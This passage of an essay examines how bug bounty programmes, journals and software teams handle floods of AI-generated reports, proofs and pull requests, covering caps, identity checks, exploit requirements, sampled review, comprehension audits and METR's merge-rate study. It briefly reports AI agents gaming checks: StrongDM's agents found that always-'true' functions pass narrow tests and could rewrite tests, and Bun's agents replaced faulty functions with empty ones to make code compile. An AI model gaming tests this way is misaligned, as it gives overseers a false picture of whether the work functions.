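Reviewers can also avoid judging strangers by relying on someone else's verdict. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer reviewed and accepted them. This saves arXiv's volunteer moderators from judging large numbers of literature surveys, which language models can produce easily. But it passes the work to journals and conferences that are also short of reviewers, and authors can no longer share these papers on arXiv before peer review.

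### Caps on open reports

A cap limits how many reports one person can have awaiting a decision at a time. Each report uses up one of those places, so submitters have a reason to send their best ones first. Unlike a fee, a cap doesn't burden people who rarely report anything.

Apple now limits open security reports and imposes temporary cooldown periods, according to HotHardware, which draws on a Financial Times report. The limits came after its engineers received many convincing reports of flaws that were made up or purely theoretical. Bynario, an Italian security start-up, had used ChatGPT-5.5 to find more than 50 potential macOS flaws within three weeks. One, in Screen Sharing, could let an attacker take full control of a Mac and had an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000. Apple's system rejected Bynario's report of this flaw because Bynario had reached its limit. Apple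 has since contacted Bynario to review the flaw.

A cap on reports works best if senders know which of their findings matter most before they reach it. But AI tools find flaws in no particular order, and the most serious one may come last. Apple could reduce this problem by letting people replace a weaker report with a better one, which would keep the number of open reports the same. Exempting critical flaws from the cap would help less on its own, since anyone can call a flaw critical.

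A cap on open reports also becomes stricter when the company takes longer to decide. If each person may have five open reports and decisions take ten weeks, one person can send a report every two weeks on average. If decisions slow to 20 weeks, the same cap allows one every four weeks. When the company falls behind, even people who send good reports can submit fewer of them.

Bugcrowd applies its cap only to accounts whose earlier reports have done badly. That would spare a firm with a good record, but a person can avoid any per-account limit by opening more accounts. Bugcrowd says it has seen people do this, both to spread out their submissions and to get around its penalties.

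### Tying reports to a person

Both large bounty platforms responded by checking who their users are. Since May 2026, people have had to prove their identity before submitting to Bugcrowd's managed bounties. They take a live selfie with a webcam and upload a passport, identity card or driving licence, according to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*. Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) reports that HackerOne introduced a similar requirement for bounties between July and September. On both platforms, unverified users can still report to programmes that offer no bounties.

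The identity check takes a little effort before a person's first report and almost none for later ones. It mainly makes bans more effective. Bans failed at curl because people could open new accounts for free. If banned people can't easily return, each bad report puts the submitter's future earnings at risk, much like a deposit. Bugcrowd says it bans accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports. Someone whose reports each have a 1% chance of being valid would have about a 90% chance of reaching that limit without a single valid report. The check burdens people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, or who don't want to give a company a copy of their passport.

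In October, HackerOne also gave its customers more control over how many reports their public programmes receive and from whom. These measures haven't reduced the total number of reports. Lee reports that the third quarter of 2026 was HackerOne's busiest on record, with 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. October's total was just below September's peak. The total might have risen further without the identity check, but HackerOne has no comparison group to show whether it would have.

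Lee also says that the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving, but gives no figure. HackerOne's business is running bounties, so it benefits if customers believe this. Even if it is true, the company was adding staff, using AI to close reports and changing its entry rules during the same months, so we can't tell from its figures which change helped.

### Closing a programme

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the vast majority were not valid. Google promises an update in the first quarter of 2027.

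The pause removes the reward regardless of a report's quality, so it discourages a researcher who has found a serious flaw as much as someone who is guessing. Google limited the damage by still handling earlier reports and accepting new ones about the supply chain, the systems that build and distribute the software. Researchers can also submit some flaws that affect its cloud products to a separate bounty. Google hasn't published the number of reports or the share that were valid, so outsiders can't judge whether a milder rule would have been enough. Google can afford to pay bounties and hire engineers, so the pause suggests that money alone doesn't solve the problem.

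Google also directs researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to the code rather than for reports of flaws. A patch gives the reviewer something definite to test, but it is weak evidence that the sender has understood the problem. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes an August test by 1Password researchers in which about half of AI-written patches left at least one way to carry out the attack. Only 26% fixed the flaw cleanly, and some of those were fragile. If the pause leads people to send Google many more patches, its engineers will have more code to review.

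### Asking for a working exploit

A fee costs the sender the same amount whether the claim is true or false, but requiring a working exploit mainly blocks false claims. Someone who has found a real flaw can often build an exploit with some extra effort, while someone who has imagined a flaw can't build a genuine exploit at all. In the formula, c rises somewhat for true claims and without limit for false ones. A newcomer with no money or reputation can meet the exploit requirement as well as anyone else.

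Several bug bounty programmes now ask submitters for proof. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires a reproducible test case for flaws in the Firefox browser. GitHub tells researchers to prepare a working proof of concept, its term for a reproducer, before they submit. OpenAI instead multiplies its basic reward for high-quality reports. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) adds that a reliable proof of concept helps OpenAI's engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker can exploit it. The multiplier rewards good evidence, but OpenAI also raised its basic rewards several times over, which increases the potential payout for a guess too.

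A separate Solana bounty, for a new voting system called Alpenglow, requires both a fee and proof. According to Colosseum, which publishes a newsletter on Solana, each report costs 0.5 SOL to submit, and the smallest listed reward is 315 SOL. If reports cost nothing to produce, the fee would deter only people with less than a 0.16% chance of earning that reward. The bounty also requires a working proof of concept at every severity level, which probably does far more to keep out guesses.

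Senders can also run such tests before they submit. XBOW, an AI tool, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking with 285 reported vulnerabilities. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads its development, credits the ranking to checking each finding with ordinary programs that give a fixed answer, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. He advises against trusting a language model's report of a vulnerability.

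But requiring proof doesn't ensure that the proof is good. The rules for Firedancer's contest, on Immunefi's *Audit Comp* page, already excluded raw output from code analysers, reports without steps to reproduce the problem, and reports that showed an attacker could reach a piece of code but not how to exploit it. Even so, well over half of the 809 reports were invalid. The fake HTTP/3 report to curl also came with a demonstration. A model can write a test program that crashes only because it misuses the code it tests, and a reviewer then has to work out why it crashed.

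To save that time, a project has to run the attachments automatically and reject those that don't work. It needs the correct version of the software and, because the attachments are designed to do harm, an isolated machine to run them on. It also needs a precise definition of success, which is easy to write for a claim like "the program crashes" and hard for one like "an attacker could read private data".

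Requiring proof doesn't reduce duplicates either, since the tenth exploit for a flaw may work as well as the first. Under Immunefi's rules, the contest even counted repeated reports of an unfixed bug as valid, so participants had little reason to avoid them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that duplicates from people using the same tools had made the project's security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Immunefi has since introduced a tool that can warn researchers about a duplicate before they submit. This saves researchers and reviewers effort, but telling a stranger that a suspected flaw matches an earlier report would also hint that the flaw is real and perhaps still unfixed.

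The requirement can also exclude valid reports. Turning a memory error into a full attack may take much longer than finding it, and the person who found it may lack the skill. If the person who found curl's HTTP/2 flaw had been able to show only a crash, a rule requiring a full attack would have excluded the report.

### Flags that only a real attack can reach

Apple has a way to define success in advance. HotHardware says that its bounty, which now pays more than $5 million for the most serious attacks, asks for verifiable proof such as target flags. The idea comes from hacking contests called capture the flag:

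1. The organiser places a secret value somewhere that an ordinary user or program can't reach.
2. The attacker breaks in and reads the value.
3. The attacker sends it to the organiser, who compares it with the original.

The comparison takes almost no time and doesn't depend on how well the attacker writes. The receiver has decided beforehand that capturing a flag amounts to an attack, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge this as they would with an ordinary reproducer, where the sender chooses what the test shows. Different flags can also stand for different degrees of control over a device, so the one an attacker captures gives some evidence of severity.

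Flags could make caps safer too. If Apple's system let through any report with a verified flag, however many reports its sender already had open, senders would gain nothing by exaggerating. Bynario's flaw would have qualified only if it led to a place where Apple had put a flag.

The main weakness of flags is that Apple can place them only where it expects attacks, and some serious flaws don't give access to any protected area. For example, an app may send a user's location to the wrong company without anyone breaking in. A person still has to read reports of such flaws, and researchers will have less reason to look for them if flags become the normal way to earn a reward.

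### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean, the program that checks mathematical proofs, takes this approach furthest. The author writes both the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and what the author has already established. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. It can also list every assumption the proof relies on, so a reader can see whether the author has added an extra one.

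Such a check could save a lot of expert time. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Refereeing each proof in First Proof's second batch took about a day and a half of expert time. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take nearly 1,100 days. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, so nobody has to search those for a missing step. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

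For the others, someone still has to compare the formal statement with what the manuscript claims. A small omission can make a famous problem trivial. The unproved twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. An author could express this formally by writing that for every number n there is a prime p, larger than n, such that p + 2 is also prime. If the author leaves out "larger than n", the numbers 3 and 5 prove the statement for every n. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the statement is true, but it is no longer the twin prime conjecture.

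The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so this comparison takes the reviewer less time than checking the proof would. It takes longer when a result concerns objects that Lean's shared library doesn't yet define, because the author has to supply the definitions and an error in one of them can change what the theorem means. If the same model wrote the manuscript, the definitions and the formal statement, the reviewer can't treat their agreement as independent evidence.

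For a known problem, a journal or contest can avoid much of this risk by writing the formal statement itself and asking only for the proof, just as Apple chooses where to put its flags. It can't do this when the author decides what to prove, as in most research.

Lean also can't assess whether a theorem is new or worth knowing. It would accept a proof that 7,919 is prime. A mathematician who spent just one hour judging the novelty and importance of each of the 722 manuscripts would need 18 full working weeks. Achim expects automated checks, including formal proofs, to free experts for this kind of judgement. In mathematics they would, unless authors use the same tools to submit so many correct but minor theorems that experts save no time.

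Most other fields have nothing as conclusive. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, rerunning the agents' code would have confirmed the numbers in both papers but would not have revealed the faults that led the experts to reject them.

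## Human review of code when output doubles

A software team inside a company usually can't limit pull requests the way a bounty programme can limit reports, by charging for them or closing its submission form for a month. The pull requests come from colleagues, and the employer wants more of them. If reviewers fall behind, the team has to change how it reviews.

### One company's attempt to double its output

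In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on its developers' spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

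The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI's share of this increase is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. They estimate that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.5 by the end of the period, though some of their other methods give smaller effects. Developers don't seem to have doubled their pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

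More developers were active by the end, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. Instead of halving the time for every review, the company left many more pull requests without any human review:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
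| A person approved it without comment | About half | About half |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people still commented on roughly two-thirds more of them than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Some approvals without comments may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and the records don't show which ones came from people who barely looked. The typical reviewer's approvals without comments doubled, though, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

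AI-written changes also took longer to review. He and colleagues compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the decision. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from reviewers' questions rather than authors redoing the work. The AI-labelled changes may also have been harder in ways the comparison didn't account for.

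The slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025. This figure fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests received written human comments. Among those that did, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

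### Why steady merge and revert rates show little

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. A manager might conclude that quality had held up while output doubled.

But the merge rate measures how many changes reviewers approve, including faulty ones they miss. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty and reviewers stop eight of them. They merge 92 changes, two of them faulty. If AI doubles the number of faulty changes to 20 per 100 and hurried reviewers still stop only eight, they again merge 92, but 12 of those are faulty, six times as many as before.

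Reverts are somewhat better evidence because they happen after the review. But someone still has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. People who haven't read the code may find the first two steps harder, and they may skip the third if an AI tool can quickly write a fix. Growth in output also hides an increase in reverts. He et al. estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, a developer's reverts rose by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so reverts became a smaller share of the total even though developers were undoing more changes.

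AI-written pull requests were also six or seven percentage points less likely to be reverts. This shows that people rarely used AI to write reverts, not how often they later undid AI-written code.

He and colleagues also checked for bug fixes in the week after each merge. Developers who submitted AI-written changes opened more fixes in the same repository (the store of a project's code and its history), but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. The data don't include which files each change touched, so they can't be used to tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out undiscovered defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. AI-written changes increased most steeply in the last months of the data, which left little time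 for slower problems to appear.

A more direct test traces known bugs back to the changes that introduced them. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, did this for 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents and 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to have introduced a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is reassuring about the code agents were writing up to November 2025, but the agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the study could count only bugs that someone had found.

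### Review in public AI projects

Data from a single company can't show how common this pattern is. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 public GitHub repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

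Bodkin and colleagues looked for three traces of AI: a note that some tools add to each saved change, a pull request opened by a known AI agent's account, and a branch (a separate working copy of the code) whose name starts with a tool's usual prefix. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had at least one of these. The true share is higher because many tools leave no trace and some ways of merging code erase it. Branch names are also unreliable evidence. Where the prefix "claude/" was the only clue, they could confirm AI use in only 42% of sampled cases. Leaving out the doubtful prefixes changes the overall share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

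They put 42 very active accounts in a separate "fleet" group. Each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a volume that suggests automation, though not necessarily AI. The group's share of merged pull requests rose from 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

| Author of the merged pull request | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | June 2026, weighted by contributors |
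|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contributor, no AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 78% |
| Ordinary contributor, AI detected | None detected | 71% | 78% |
| Fleet account | 44–55% | 20% | 44% |

The last column weights each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests, and the gap between AI-assisted and other work disappears. A few repositories with many AI-assisted pull requests and little review therefore probably account for much of the gap. The fall in human review of fleet accounts' pull requests is also mostly due to a change in which repositories those accounts work in. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, people reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in June 2026, close to the level of early 2024.

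The human review rate across all three groups fell from about 77% in March 2024 to 68% in June 2026. The rate for ordinary contributors barely changed, so the decline comes from the growing share of work by fleet accounts and, to a lesser extent, from AI-assisted work.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. For ordinary contributors without detected AI use, the rate fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention, but part of the fall comes from longer pull requests. Their figures imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on each fell by about a quarter. Some of the added lines may be in generated files that need no comment, but reviewers who comment less on a change that is 60% longer are probably reading it less closely.

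By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found, using other public data, that in mid-2025 projects merged over half of agent-written pull requests without human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had requested them. Agents' work gets less independent review than people's if that developer counts as the author, and more if not.

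### How reviewers are adapting

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most with heavy review loads, and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there in the summer of 2026.

Of those surveyed, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since AI-assisted coding began, while 22% said it had become easier. For 35%, at least half of their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. Most (71%) said their reviews now focused more on design and purpose. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools were catching the small errors. Others no longer had time to read line by line.

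Reviewers also can't rely on the author as much as before. Of those surveyed, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. One interviewee used to check less closely when the author had a good record, but now felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. Reviewers who don't know how much of the code the author has read lose a quick way to decide where to look.

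Most people who used AI for reviewing said it made their reviews faster and better. But they found it no easier to keep up than people who didn't use it, and if anything slightly harder. This suggests that the tools hadn't removed the backlog, but it doesn't show that they fail, since overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try them.

When asked which changes to their team's process had helped most, 27% of respondents chose having authors review their own work before submitting it, and 26% chose having authors explain its purpose. Like requiring a reproducer, these measures move work to the sender, who should already know the answers to the reviewer's questions. Reviewers also changed their own habits. The most common change, reported by 57%, was being more selective about which parts of a pull request they read. They ranked this about as helpful as setting aside more time.

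These are opinions from one company, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. Nobody measured whether selective readers missed more defects. The interviewees and survey respondents also disagreed in places. Some interviewees complained that authors increasingly mishandled their comments, but respondents found this less common than before. The people with the most reviews may see more of the worst cases.

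### Why releases have risen less than code

More merged changes don't necessarily mean more finished software. The commit and release figures that Bhati cites come from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, who matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week one year earlier. For those using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, the increase shrank at almost every step towards a release:

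| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If X is the amount of code arriving at a stage and H is the human effort there, a simple version with equal weights gives the output as

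Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X and H both start at 1. If X rises to 2.5 while H stays the same, output rises by 23%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%.

Review takes some of that human effort, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Most of the drop from 17.3 to 2.5 happens before anyone opens a pull request, so much of it probably reflects wordier code and larger changes. A team with a fixed release schedule may put twice as much into each release without releasing more often. People also have to decide what to build, test the result and prepare it for users.

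Demand may be a limit too. More new apps are appearing in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them, and faster review would solve neither problem.

At the company He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests rose almost as fast as submitted ones, so review did little to slow output. People examined a smaller share of the code. A gap between code and releases can therefore overstate the delay that review causes, and a small gap may mean that reviewers are letting work through with less scrutiny.

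### Reading a random sample

If a team can't read every change, it can read some of them. Suppose a share d of all changes is defective and a reviewer reads n changes chosen at random. The chance that all of them are sound is (1 − d)^n, so the chance of meeting at least one defective change is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If 5% of changes are defective, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of including at least one defective change. The total number of changes hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 is enough for 5,000 changes or 500,000. At four hours per change, one reviewer would need about six weeks to read the sample.

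Reviewing a random sample of changes is good for estimating how common defects are, but it catches few of them. If 100 of 2,000 changes are defective, a reviewer who reads 59 will find about three and miss the other 97. If she finds none, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the changes are defective, but there could still be dozens of defective changes.

The formula also assumes that she notices every defect in the changes she reads. If she notices only a share q, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − dq)^n. With q at one half, 59 changes give a 78% chance instead of 95%. The table shows how many she must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one defect:

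| Share of changes that are defective | If she notices every defect | If she notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Reviewing randomly chosen changes is therefore a poor way to find rare but serious flaws. If one change in 1,000 contains a security hole, even a reviewer who never misses a hole would need about six years of full-time work to have a 95% chance of finding one.

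When defects are clustered, a reviewer who saves time by reading many changes from the same place may miss them. Suppose a company has 20 equally busy repositories, and every change in one of them is defective while the others have no defects, so 5% of all changes are defective. A reviewer who reads 59 changes chosen at random from the whole company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one defective change. If the reviewer instead picks one repository at random and reads 59 changes there, the chance is only 5%, because 19 of the 20 repositories have no defects to find.

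### Choosing what to read by risk

Reviewers can find more defects by reading the changes they think are riskiest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and 30 of those 50 are among the 200 changes that alter complicated old code. A reviewer who reads 100 changes at random will come across about five defective ones. If she picks all 100 from those 200, she will come across about 15.

But she will then miss the 20 defects elsewhere, and she can't use her results to estimate how common defects are in the company's code as a whole. If her idea of what is risky is wrong or out of date, nothing she reads will correct it. It therefore makes sense to keep part of the reading random, which also makes it harder for authors to avoid scrutiny by learning which kinds of change nobody reads.

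The likely harm matters as well as the chance of a defect. If a defect would cause a loss L, and reading the change costs h, then reading is worthwhile when

dqL > h

Suppose reading a change costs $200 and the reviewer notices half of all defects. A change to a chart's layout has a 5% chance of a defect that would cost $500 to fix. Reading it saves $12.50 on average, so it isn't worth the time. A change to the login system has a 1% chance of a defect, but that defect could cost $1 million. Reading it saves $5,000 on average.

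By this rule, a team should read every change to the login system, even though each is less likely to be defective than the chart. The same applies to code that handles payments or limits what an AI agent may do. Reviewing only a sample of such code would let the team estimate how many dangerous changes had gone through, but not catch them all. A reader can still miss defects when reading everything, so the most critical changes may need a second reader. The team also has to watch for changes elsewhere that affect critical code indirectly.

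Teams disagree about how much code people should read in full. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require human review of every pull request, while the company StrongDM tells its coding agents that people must not review the code. A team that reads none of its code has to rely on tests and other automatic checks. In their study of one company, He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The company they studied could have met its output target without doing either.

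### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose taking samples of people's understanding as well as their code. They worry that staff at AI companies are losing track of what their own systems contain, and quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They call their remedy a comprehension audit:

1. Independent auditors follow the company's work and choose one contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. It may include many pull requests.
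2. They study it, then call a meeting at short notice so that the team can't learn the material specially.
3. The team answers questions about the design, code, process and results, for perhaps ninety minutes. People may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. At least one person must understand each important part, but nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does.
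5. After a fail, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything.

In one invented example, a team has built a program that ranks experiments and promotes the best. The team lead tells the auditors that the program leaves out any run that stopped early, but the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, although its tests had passed and someone had reviewed every pull request.

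The audit doesn't check whether the work is right. In another example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because he can explain what he did and admits what he can't justify. Similarly, a team could understand its code well and still miss a security hole.

The sampling formula applies here too. If teams would fail a quarter of all audits, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers comment less.

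No company has yet tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading rules need testing. The auditors would have to be experts with long access to the company's work, and such people are as scarce as good reviewers. They might also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. But a few audits could affect much more work than the auditors examine, if people read their code more carefully knowing they might have to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to check an automated system's output.

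## Judging work by how it behaves

A behavioural check measures what users depend on, since hardly anyone who relies on curl or a banking app has read its code. A team may be able to explain every line of its code to an auditor and still release software that fails.

Behavioural checks also scale better than reading. Once someone has written a test, a machine can rerun it after every change for almost nothing, while a reader has to start again each time. If a company's output doubles, it can rent twice as many machines in an afternoon, but it can't hire experienced reviewers that quickly.

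Tests can also expose errors that look fine on the page. Zietsman (2026), who argues for writing tests from a specification, describes a function that calculates how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The rule is 30 minutes' worth for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, but the two values were deliberately swapped in the function. A reader who doesn't know the rule might even find the swapped version more plausible, because larger aircraft seem to need more reserve. A test that checks the rule fails immediately. The comparison is unfair, though, because whoever designed the test already knew where the error was.

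### Bun's move to another programming language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner created it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. He had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and Bun kept suffering from memory leaks and use-after-free errors like the one in curl's HTTP/2 code. Rust, another language, rejects many such errors before the program can run. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days that May, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once:

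1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. Two AI reviewers checked each translation.
3. The agents worked through about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.
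5. Sumner merged the result once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running.

The translation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it. It added just over a million lines, and one person reading 500 lines an hour would have taken about a working year to read them.

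This was possible because Bun had an extensive test suite and an existing program to compare against, which most new software lacks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the old and new versions, and on Linux alone they make almost 1.4 million individual checks. The old program also defined the right behaviour in cases that no test covered, so an agent that was unsure what the Rust code should do could look at the Zig code.

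Even so, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the translation and broke after it. In one, the agents left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Someone reading the two versions side by side could have caught this, because a comment in the Rust code marked the number as a placeholder.

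The new version introduced nineteen regressions, all since fixed, which is few for a change of this size, and it also fixes 128 older bugs. Anthropic has shipped it inside its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison found traces of it in his own copy. However, the account is Sumner's own, and he did the work with his employer's model.

The port also involved a lot of reading. AI reviewers examined every change, and Sumner compared much of the Rust with the original himself. He also read the agents' output as they worked. At one point the agents were replacing faulty functions with empty ones to make the code compile, so he had to change their instructions.

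### A team that doesn't read its code

StrongDM, a security software company, started its AI team with the rules "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). According to StrongDM, people decide what the software should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter, and agents do the rest.

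Ordinary tests weren't enough for this. The agents found that a function which always answers "true" can pass a narrow test, and they could rewrite any test stored with the code. McCarthy describes three replacements:

- A *scenario* is a story of what a user does from start to finish. The team often keeps scenarios outside the code, and a language model judges whether the software has met them.
- *Satisfaction* is the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.
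- The *Digital Twin Universe* is a set of imitations of outside services that the software depends on, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

Keeping scenarios where the agents can't edit them solves a real problem, but the satisfaction score can still hide a serious fault. If 970 of 1,000 runs succeed, the 30 failures might be unrelated mishaps, or they might all come from one scenario, such as cutting off a dismissed employee's access. Both cases give a score of 97%, but the second would be alarming in a security product. An imitation of Okta may also differ from the real service, so the software could pass every scenario and still fail for customers.

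McCarthy gives no figures for defects or outages, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how good the results are. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the legal objection that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work, while at StrongDM no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the imitation service. That makes it hard to trace a failure to anyone. The company could reply that people chose what the software had to do, but that answer would not help much if the scenarios were sound and the code failed in a way that none of them covered.

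### Fixes that passed the tests

Maintainers may refuse code even when it passes its tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often this happens. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a fix for each issue, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 issues. All but 31 of these pull requests had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them whether AI or a person had written each change.

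The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though each had once been good enough to merge. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, merge rates were 24.2 percentage points lower than test scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers would have merged its fix on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the fixes that pass.

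The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- The fix didn't solve the issue or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch much of the first two, but not poor quality, which mostly affects whoever has to change the code later. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor but also had more fixes rejected for not working. With Claude Opus 4, more of the failures were due to quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

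METR doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a fix after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality complaints. The maintainers were judging old issues without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study also covers only one benchmark and one way of running the agents.

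The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may be quite different now. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, since test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates. This evidence nearly disappears if one counts only models that were the best available at release.

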